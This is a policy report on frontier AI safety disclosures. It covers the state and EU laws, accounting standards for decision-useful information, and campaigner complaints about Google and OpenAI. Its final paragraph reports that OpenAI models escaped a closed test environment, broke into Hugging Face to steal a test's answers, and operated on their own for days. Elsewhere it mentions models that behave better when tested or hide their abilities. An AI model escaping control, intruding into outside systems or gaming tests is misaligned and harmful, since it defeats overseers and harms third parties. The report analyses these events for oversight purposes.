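# Making Frontier AI Developers' Safety Disclosures Useful for Decisions

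## What frontier developers disclose, and to whom

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have published documents explaining how they plan to manage severe risks from those models, the results of their tests on a given model, and why they released it. The main risks are that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a serious cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. These disclosures were voluntary at first, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that require parts of them.

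People outside the companies rely on these disclosures to make decisions. A regulator has to choose which company to investigate, an analyst has to judge whether one model is more dangerous than another, and a campaigner wants to know whether a company kept its word. How much the documents help depends first on which ones a reader can get, because the public never sees some of them, and then on what the law requires developers to include.

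| Document | What it covers | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's standing policy on severe risks | Review at least yearly; publication of material changes within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| System card | One model's tests, safeguards and release decision | By custom, at release | The public |
| Transparency report (state law) | Basic facts about one model; large developers add risk summaries | Before or at deployment | The public, with redactions |
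| Internal-use risk summary (state law) | Risks from models the developer uses in-house | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A state agency |
| EU Model Report | One model's risk assessment and the case for accepting its risks | By the time the model goes on the EU market | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| Audit report (Illinois) | The developer's compliance with the Illinois law | Yearly from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions |

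### The system card and the safety framework

The system card descends from the model card. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a short document describing its intended uses, the data used to test it and how well it works for different groups of people. They were concerned with unequal performance, such as an image classifier that makes more mistakes on some faces than on others, rather than with catastrophic risk. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a much longer "system card" that also reported tests for dangerous abilities, and other developers followed. Google still calls its similar documents model cards. Some of these documents run to well over a hundred pages.

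A system card covers one model, while a safety framework sets company-wide policy on which risks to watch for, how to test models, and what to do if the tests come out badly. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed three months later and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, around a summit in Seoul, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks and to name the point at which a risk would be too great to accept. No authority could penalise a company for breaking these commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine American and international regimes, puts the number of signatories at 20 and ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine.

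California's legislature had meanwhile passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which required much less. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the dropped provisions included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, safety duties that began before training, yearly independent audits, and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. The remaining requirements were mostly for paperwork that the big developers already produced. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law.

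### Thresholds, tests and elicitation

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, set one at the point where a model could give someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI committed not to release a model past that point without corresponding safeguards.

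Developers cannot measure "real help" directly, so they run dangerous-capability tests as stand-ins. Some are exams on laboratory problems in virology. Others test whether the model can break into a mock computer network. The expensive ones compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it with only the internet. The developer then has to use judgment to argue from the scores whether the model has reached the threshold.

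A test score reflects what a model did under the tester's conditions, which may be much less than what it can do. Testers try to close this gap through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, tuning and computing power to draw out the model's full ability. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test it could have passed, so testers often use a version without the refusals. The number of tries also matters. If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a hacking task on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer could honestly report either 10% or 65%, but the larger number is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

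Readers therefore need to know how hard the tester tried before a low score can reassure them, but a high score is worrying even if the tester made little effort.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the American pattern. The idea is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get some means of checking. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) takes its name for this approach from an earlier expert report to the state.

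SB 53 divides the developers it covers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nearly all the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

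The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, or an act like murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Mass manipulation of voters is outside the definition, regardless of how much harm it does.

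Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. They include its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's oversight. But the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each topic. The California Legislature set no threshold of its own, prescribed no test and left outside assessment optional. A developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, which gives the framework some force but also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to write cautiously.

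A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the developer is below the revenue threshold, the report needs only seven items, which fit on a page: the company's website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card that includes all this counts as the report, so in practice the two are usually the same document. The statute doesn't specify how long or detailed a summary has to be, or require a developer to explain its elicitation. A developer could cut a long system card down to a few pages and still reasonably claim to comply.

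Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the same office within 15 days, and these reports are exempt too. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the public gets a yearly report with anonymised totals.

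A developer may redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

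### New York and Illinois

New York began with a harsher bill and then moved closer to California's law. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

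Another law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls the frameworks and transparency reports in the two states identical. They are very nearly identical. The lists of topics match, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Whether the difference in wording matters will depend on the new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers New York's law. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, and a developer that wants its own schedule for internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file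 a statement of who owns them and whom to contact.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly repeats California's wording and takes its fines, ownership filing and 72-hour deadline from New York. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable.

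The auditor checks compliance with the Act's disclosure and framework duties, and cannot have any financial interest in the developer except a fee that does not depend on the result. Developers must let the auditor see unredacted material, though they can require on-site reading and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, so the auditor, whom the developer picks and pays, may see more than the state does.

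John Bailey, who compares the three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a reasonable argument for letting developers set the thresholds, but a weaker one for letting them decide the form and depth of a summary.

### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, by contrast, the regulator receives the fullest document and the public receives less. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance in another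 way.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report, though this can come up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The report must describe the model and how the company built it, justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company ran and scored its tests and how it elicited the model's abilities, and include a few random samples of the model's outputs. None of the three American states requires this much detail.

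The Code also covers a wider range of risks, including harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. But signatories have to publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Analysts outside the AI Office may well learn more from the system card than from these summaries.

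The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them on the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Changes under way

Neither federal nor state rules are settled. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress had not enacted that draft or any successor by early December, so the state duties stand. All three states let developers meet an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one, instead of state requirements. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it covers the whole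 Act, provided that the standard also requires independent audits.

California may soon ask developers for more than documents. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18, he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, a cap on AI self-improvement and emergency state power to shut AI down (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026). Months earlier, CSIS had written that shutdown provisions no longer had much support.

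## When information is useful for a decision

Lawmakers have specified which documents frontier developers must produce, but have written much less about what would make those documents useful. Accountants have worked on the same problem for decades, because managers write financial reports and know far more than the outsiders who use them to make decisions. In 2006 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules most countries outside the United States use, and its American counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), tried to agree on an answer. Their discussion paper, the IASB's *Preliminary Views on an improved Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, had "decision-useful" in its subtitle.

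Information is decision-useful if it could change what a reader decides to do. This requires a particular reader, a choice between at least two actions, and some possible result that would lead the reader to choose differently. Information can be decision-useful even if it doesn't end up changing the decision. A regulator that reads a clean test report may do what it would have done anyway, but the report was still useful if a bad result would have appeared in it and changed the regulator's mind.

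### The accountants' six qualities

The boards later published a shared list of six qualities that make information useful. The list remains, almost word for word, in the *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* of the IFRS Foundation (the IASB's parent body) and in FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018). Two of the qualities, relevance and faithful representation, are fundamental, and information that lacks either one doesn't help anyone make good decisions.

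Relevant information can affect a decision by helping the reader predict something or by confirming or correcting an earlier judgment. For example, a score on a dangerous-capability test could help a regulator both predict what an attacker would be able to do with the model and check whether last year's prediction was accurate.

Faithful representation means that the words and numbers match the thing they describe. Ideally they are complete, neutral and free from error. An estimate that turns out to be wrong can still count as free from error if the company calls it an estimate, explains the limits of the method and applies the method properly. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 10% of attempts at a hacking task, and adds that its testers spent only two days on elicitation. That report is faithful even if an attacker later gets the model to succeed 60% of the time, but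 it would not be if the developer had presented 10% as the limit of the model's ability.

Information can also be faithful but useless. FASB's example is a company that receives a building through a government grant and correctly reports that the building cost nothing. Similarly, a developer might truthfully announce that its new model passed a safety test that every model has passed for two years.

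The other four qualities make relevant and faithful information more useful:

- **Comparability** lets readers identify real similarities and differences between items. Both boards warn that this is not uniformity, because making unlike things look alike is as unhelpful as making like things look different.
- **Verifiability** means that knowledgeable, independent observers could broadly agree that a description is faithful. They might observe the thing directly, as an auditor does by counting cash, or check the inputs and redo the calculation.
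- **Timeliness** means that the information arrives while it can still influence the decision.
- **Understandability** comes from classifying and presenting information clearly and concisely.

Whether a document is timely depends on the decision. California's SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it deploys a model. That is soon enough for a business choosing which model to buy, but too late for anyone who would have wanted to delay the release.

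Both boards treat cost as a limit on reporting. Companies do most of the work, but readers also bear costs because they have to analyse the information and find or estimate whatever is missing.

### Materiality

Materiality applies the general idea of relevance to one company's report, and the two boards define it differently. The IASB counts an item as material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence" what the report's primary users decide. FASB counts an item as material if including or correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. FASB adopted this wording in 2018 to match the definition that the US securities regulator, the courts and auditors use, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2018).

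The difference could matter a good deal for AI. Suppose a developer finds weak signs that its model behaves better when it detects a test, and the finding has a one-in-four chance of leading a regulator to order more tests. The finding is plausibly material under the IASB's definition, since it *could* influence the decision, but it is harder to call that influence *probable*, as FASB's definition requires. If the developer discloses the finding in one sentence on page 140 of a system card, the IASB's definition covers that too, because it includes obscuring information, while FASB's mentions only omission and misstatement.

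For safety disclosures, something close to the IASB's definition of "material" makes more sense, because the harms are large enough that even a modest chance of changing a decision justifies including the information. So information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could change the decision of the reader the report is for. Burying it can have the same effect as leaving it out.

Neither board sets a numerical cutoff. FASB argues that a fixed rule replaces a judgment about one company with a general judgment, which is not always better. This is also a reasonable concern about a standard form for AI developers. But having no cutoff leaves the judgment to the company, and in accounting an outside auditor then checks it. No American state will require an outside audit of a frontier developer until Illinois's requirement begins in 2028.

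### Transparency, length and readability

Transparent information is not always useful, though people often use the two words as if they meant the same thing. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise how people debating algorithms sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. These are separate abilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect every number in it and still not know whether it would help someone make a pathogen. A campaigner who does find out may have no power to act on it. *Transparent to whom* makes the related point that algorithms cannot be held accountable unless there is a critical audience for the disclosure.

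Information can also be useful without being public. The public never sees the full EU Model Report, but the AI Office can use it to decide whether to run its own evaluation of a model.

Length is also a poor guide to usefulness. A longer system card is more likely to contain the fact a reader needs, but the reader is less likely to find it. A readable document isn't necessarily useful either. A one-page statement that a model poses "no significant additional risk" is easy to read, but it gives a regulator no way to tell whether the developer tested for that risk properly. The IFRS Foundation notes that some things are inherently complex, and that leaving them out would make a report easier to understand but incomplete and possibly misleading. It assumes that readers know the field reasonably well and study the report diligently, and that they may sometimes need an adviser.

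### What a report is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better someone can expect to do with it than without it. The invented numbers below make this definition precise.

A regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody intervenes, the harm costs 100. Intervening costs 15 and prevents the harm. With no report, the expected cost of doing nothing is 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is less than 15, so the regulator does nothing. It would intervene only if it thought the chance of danger was above 15%, where the expected harm equals the cost of intervening.

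Now suppose the developer must submit a report of tests that flag 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The tests flag 90 dangerous models and 180 safe ones, so a third of the 270 flagged models are dangerous. That is well above 15%, so the regulator intervenes in all 270, at a cost of 4,050. The 10 dangerous models that the tests missed cost another 1,000. The total is 5,050, or about 5 per model, which is half the expected cost without the report.

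A weaker report raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. It is still informative, because a model that sets off the alarm is more likely to be dangerous than one that doesn't. But the alarm now goes off for 60 dangerous models and 360 safe ones, so only 14% of the flagged models are dangerous. The regulator's best choice is still to do nothing, whether or not the alarm goes off, so the report has no value for its decision. A report that never raises an alarm has no value either, because it gives the regulator no new information.

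| Report | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm | Best policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | Never intervene | 10 |
| Alarm for 90% of dangerous and 20% of safe models | 33% | 1.4% | Intervene after an alarm | 5.05 |
| Alarm for 60% of dangerous and 40% of safe models | 14% | 7% | Never intervene | 10 |
| Always "safe" | – | 10% | Never intervene | 10 |

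The less accurate report is more useful here. The report that labels every model "safe" is right about 900 models in 1,000, while the one that halves the regulator's costs is right about only 810. Missing a dangerous model costs much more than raising a false alarm, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

The weak report could still be useful if intervening cost less. At a cost of 12 instead of 15, a 14% chance of danger would justify intervening, and the report would save the regulator about 1 per model. Weak reports can also be useful together. If two independent tests, each as weak as this one, both raise an alarm, the chance of danger rises to 20%, which justifies intervening even at a cost of 15. So some evidence that can't change a decision by itself is still worth keeping.

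A perfect report would lead the regulator to intervene only in the 100 dangerous models. The average cost would then be 1.5 per model, so no report could save more than 8.5 per model. If producing and reading a report cost more than that, the regulator and developer together would be better off without it.

### Different readers, different decisions

The regulator in the example is only one reader. Others face different choices and need different facts.

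| Reader | A decision | Information that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to order more tests of a model | How hard the developer tried to elicit dangerous abilities, and what it left untested |
| Legislator | Whether to make outside audits compulsory | How often developers, over several years, fell short of their own frameworks |
| Campaigner | Whether to file a complaint that a developer broke its commitments | The exact commitment in force on the release date, and what the developer did |
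| Investor | Whether to hold the company's shares or vote against a director | Exposure to fines and forced withdrawals, and who on the board is responsible for risk |
| Rival developer's safety team | Whether to run the same test or adopt the same safeguard | The method in enough detail to repeat it, including what went wrong |

The same disclosure can be useful to some readers and not to others. Suppose a system card reports that a software fault cut short the developer's virology test. For a regulator, this may be the most important sentence in the card, because a low score on an unfinished test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. A rival developer's team would want to know about the fault so that it can avoid it. To a campaigner, the interruption matters only if the developer's framework promised that test. Most investors could safely ignore it.

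Accountants design financial reports for a defined group of readers. The IASB names investors, lenders and other creditors as the primary users, partly because many of them cannot demand information from the company directly. When critics asked for a wider group, the board replied that its framework might become "unduly abstract or vague" without a defined group, according to the published reasons for the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*. The board also considered separate reports for different readers, but decided that a single general report was still cheaper and more efficient.

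Investors and lenders mostly want to know about the same thing, the company's future cash flows, but the readers of a system card have no comparable shared interest. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) therefore argue that AI companies should first identify a report's readers and the decisions they need to make, and then work out what is material. Both have long experience of corporate sustainability reporting. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They doubt that one report could satisfy everyone, since some readers care about the model, some about the product built on it and some about the company. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule, with consistent methods, rather than through occasional blog posts and essays.

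They are right about the starting point, but some of their examples reflect the needs of investors, who are the focus of much of their work. For instance, they think benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to policymakers, and that facts about strategy and board responsibility are more likely to be material. That may be true for a legislator, but a regulator with technical staff, deciding whether to test a model again, needs the results and the test conditions far more than the name of the responsible director.

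*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting "decision-relevant information" by recipient. Details of current and planned training runs would go only to government. Test results, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also be reported to independent experts, and to other developers if they reported in return. Sorting by recipient helps when information that one reader needs would be harmful to publish. For example, a rival's safety team may need the exact prompts that got past a safeguard, but publishing them would also help attackers. The scheme offers much less to campaigners and ordinary investors, who are not among its recipients.

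By the accountants' logic, the public system card should serve independent researchers, journalists, campaigners and customers, who, unlike regulators with legal powers, cannot demand better documents from the developer.

### Information that reaches people when they choose

A report may contain the right facts and still have no effect because nobody consults it when making the decision. In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of the routines of both the people who use it and the companies that provide it. Users have to see the information when they are choosing, in a form that is easy to use, and choose differently because of it. Companies then have to notice the change and find it worthwhile to improve.

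Their best-known example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. The county had inspected restaurants for years. In January 1998, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens, it began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade, which many cities in the county required them to display in the window. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* compares inspection results and tax records from before and after the change. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

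That last figure made the study famous, but it has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Illness then dropped across the region. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they got the same apparent benefit. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, still found a marked fall in illness compared with central and northern California, but not a statistically significant one compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In an earlier version of their critique, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that better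 study designs lacked the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. So grading may have prevented illness, but the hospital data don't show that it did.

The critics did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, the ones relevant to routines. Evidence from San Francisco also supports those findings. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores on its restaurant pages, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

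The comparison with AI is limited. A letter grade is nearly enough for the small, frequent choices diners make, while a regulator makes a few complicated ones. Grades also gave people a reason to inflate scores. Jin and Leslie found a sharp spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors were overlooking a violation to help restaurants just short of it. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports similar grade inflation in San Diego. Those inspectors were public officials with no stake in the restaurants, whereas frontier developers mostly score their own models against thresholds they chose.

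### Purposes other than decisions

Some people object that usefulness for decisions is too narrow a test of disclosure, which is also supposed to build trust, deter recklessness and advance science. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, lists accountability, competition and public trust among the benefits of transparency. Accountants also disagree about whether the test is too narrow. IFAC's *Qualitative Characteristics* (2023), which covers public-sector accounts, names accountability as an objective alongside decision-making.

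The IASB faced a version of this objection in 2018, when some respondents wanted a separate objective of helping investors judge how well managers had looked after the company. The board refused, reasoning that investors judge managers in order to make decisions, such as whether to replace them, and that this judgment "is not an end in itself".

The same reply also works for deterrence. Kolt and colleagues suggest that requiring developers to report test results could discourage them from sacrificing safety for speed. But a developer has reason to worry about a bad result only if somebody might act on it. In the worked example, the regulator never acts on the weak report, so the report gives the developer no reason to fear the regulator, though customers or journalists might still react. If deterrence worked perfectly, every report would be clean and the regulator would never intervene, but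 the reports would still be decision-useful because a bad one would have changed what the regulator did.

Public trust is a benefit of disclosure only if disclosing bad results would reduce it. Trust can affect decisions, since people who trust a developer may use its products or oppose new rules. But a disclosure that raises trust whatever the tests found is as uninformative as a report that always rates a model "safe".

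The reply is weakest for science. Researchers often can't say in advance how they will use a dataset or a detailed account of a failed test, and the most valuable use may be one nobody has thought of. If developers had to publish only what served a named reader and a known decision, they could leave such material out. It is safer to use known decisions to set the minimum a developer must disclose, and to allow for disclosure beyond it.

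## How regulators, analysts and civil society use the reports

People outside the companies use safety disclosures, but most of the evidence for this comes from the readers with the least power. Campaigners publicise what they find and researchers publish scores, while regulators seldom say which documents they read or what they did as a result. Some evidence shows what readers think of the documents and how they use them in public, but much less shows whether this changes what developers do.

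### What readers said in 2023

In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) asked 19 outsiders who had worked on AI policy or advocacy about the documents that AI companies publish. They held hour-long online sessions between July and October 2023. Thirteen participants were in civil society and six in law or regulation, and all but three were in the United States.

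Each session had three parts. Participants first imagined a "magic paper" that would answer any question about an AI system, and listed what they would ask it. They then chose a real document from a short list and thought aloud as they read it. The list included Google's model cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes and Meta's "system cards", which had little in common with today's system cards (one explained how Instagram picks the posts in a user's feed). In the third part, participants looked at hypothetical scenarios and suggested better ways to hold companies to account.

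The participants thought such documents were valuable, but the researchers identified four barriers to using them to protect people from harm.

One criticism was that the documents put the people affected by an AI system second. They covered what developers want to know, such as dataset properties and accuracy, but included very little about how customers would use the system, which is where the harm happens. A civil society researcher reading about face recognition said that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Another participant noticed that Meta disclosed only some of the rules behind the Instagram feed, and suspected that it had picked the harmless ones.

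Participants also thought that companies chose their best-behaved models to document. A company has little reason to document a controversial or unfinished system, and its lawyers may object to any written admission that it knew of a harm. Companies are therefore least likely to document the models that most need outside scrutiny.

The third barrier was relying too much on transparency to bring about change. One researcher called transparency the least controversial thing to ask for and the least likely to make companies do anything right. Some participants worried that documenting a harm could make it seem normal, or help a company keep selling a product that shouldn't be sold at all.

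Participants felt that some documents shifted responsibility onto users. One participant took the opening of a Transparency Note to mean that customers had to make smart choices. She wanted to know what choices Microsoft had made for them.

Participants wanted much more information about the decisions behind a model: who chose the problem it should solve, how the company rewarded its staff, and how much it paid the people who labelled the data. They asked for realistic examples of failure. They also wanted to see documents for unfinished models, under some arrangement that made it safe for companies to share them, so that outsiders could help fix problems before release.

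All three researchers did this work at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was paying for it. The participants may therefore have been friendlier to the industry than their colleagues. The study also collected only opinions and didn't test whether participants could find a particular fact in the document or use it to make a real decision.

The bigger limitation is that the study predates today's system cards. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 a few months earlier, but it wasn't on the list. Nobody in the study read a report on whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The complaint about showing only the best models is also weaker now, because California's SB 53 requires a report on every new frontier model a developer releases. But civil society still can't see documents for unfinished models, because the state keeps the summaries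 of in-house risks confidential.

### The protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, campaigners made good use of the lack of a safety report from Google. The company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, promising to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders helped assess its models. On March 25, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use but had published nothing about safety tests.

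PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a dated account of what followed. PauseAI is an activist group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Google published a card on April 16 that did not mention external testing. On April 28, it added a reference to external testers but did not name them.

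On August 29, PauseAI UK published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 63 members of the UK's national and devolved legislatures. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for future safety reports. It also asks the company to state, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups tested the model and when.

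Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). A spokesperson said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among those that had checked Gemini 2.5. This was new information, because Google had declined in April to tell reporters whether the institute was involved. But the spokesperson did not say when the institute ran its tests, so they may have come after the release. The statement also included no timetable and no new definition of deployment.

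It is hard to tell how much else the pressure achieved. The first model card was six pages long, and a longer report followed in late June, two months before the letter. Nolan notes that Google had already said in May it would publish a fuller report with the final version of the model.

The protest shows how one careful reader can inform many others. PauseAI's volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign, so most of the signatories probably relied on the campaigners' account rather than on the model card. The campaigners needed only a public promise and the dates of the release and the report, so they did not have to interpret any test results.

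The case also depended on how Google labelled its model, which it said was "experimental". Nolan reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring because it was "not a frontier model". Google's argument would be hard to make in California now, since SB 53 generally treats making a model available to third parties as deployment. A developer could still make OpenAI's argument if its model falls below the law's computing threshold.

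### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, compared this with OpenAI's framework. It argued that the framework required special safeguards to stop any model rated High in cybersecurity from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place. SB 53, in effect since January, required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the group claimed that the release broke the law.

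OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the new system card. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and had relied on stand-in tests and its own experts' judgment.

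Critics objected to both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

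The reports were useful to the Midas Project, which could not have made its complaint without a published framework and a system card to compare. But it couldn't settle the matter itself, because the answer depended on what a disputed sentence meant and on tests that only OpenAI could fully examine. The California attorney general, the only one who can sue under SB 53, has the power to find out. Nolan asked the attorney general's office about the case, but it declined to confirm or deny any investigation, so the public cannot tell whether the complaint led to anything.

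The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model, and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question was fair for the July models, but the incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

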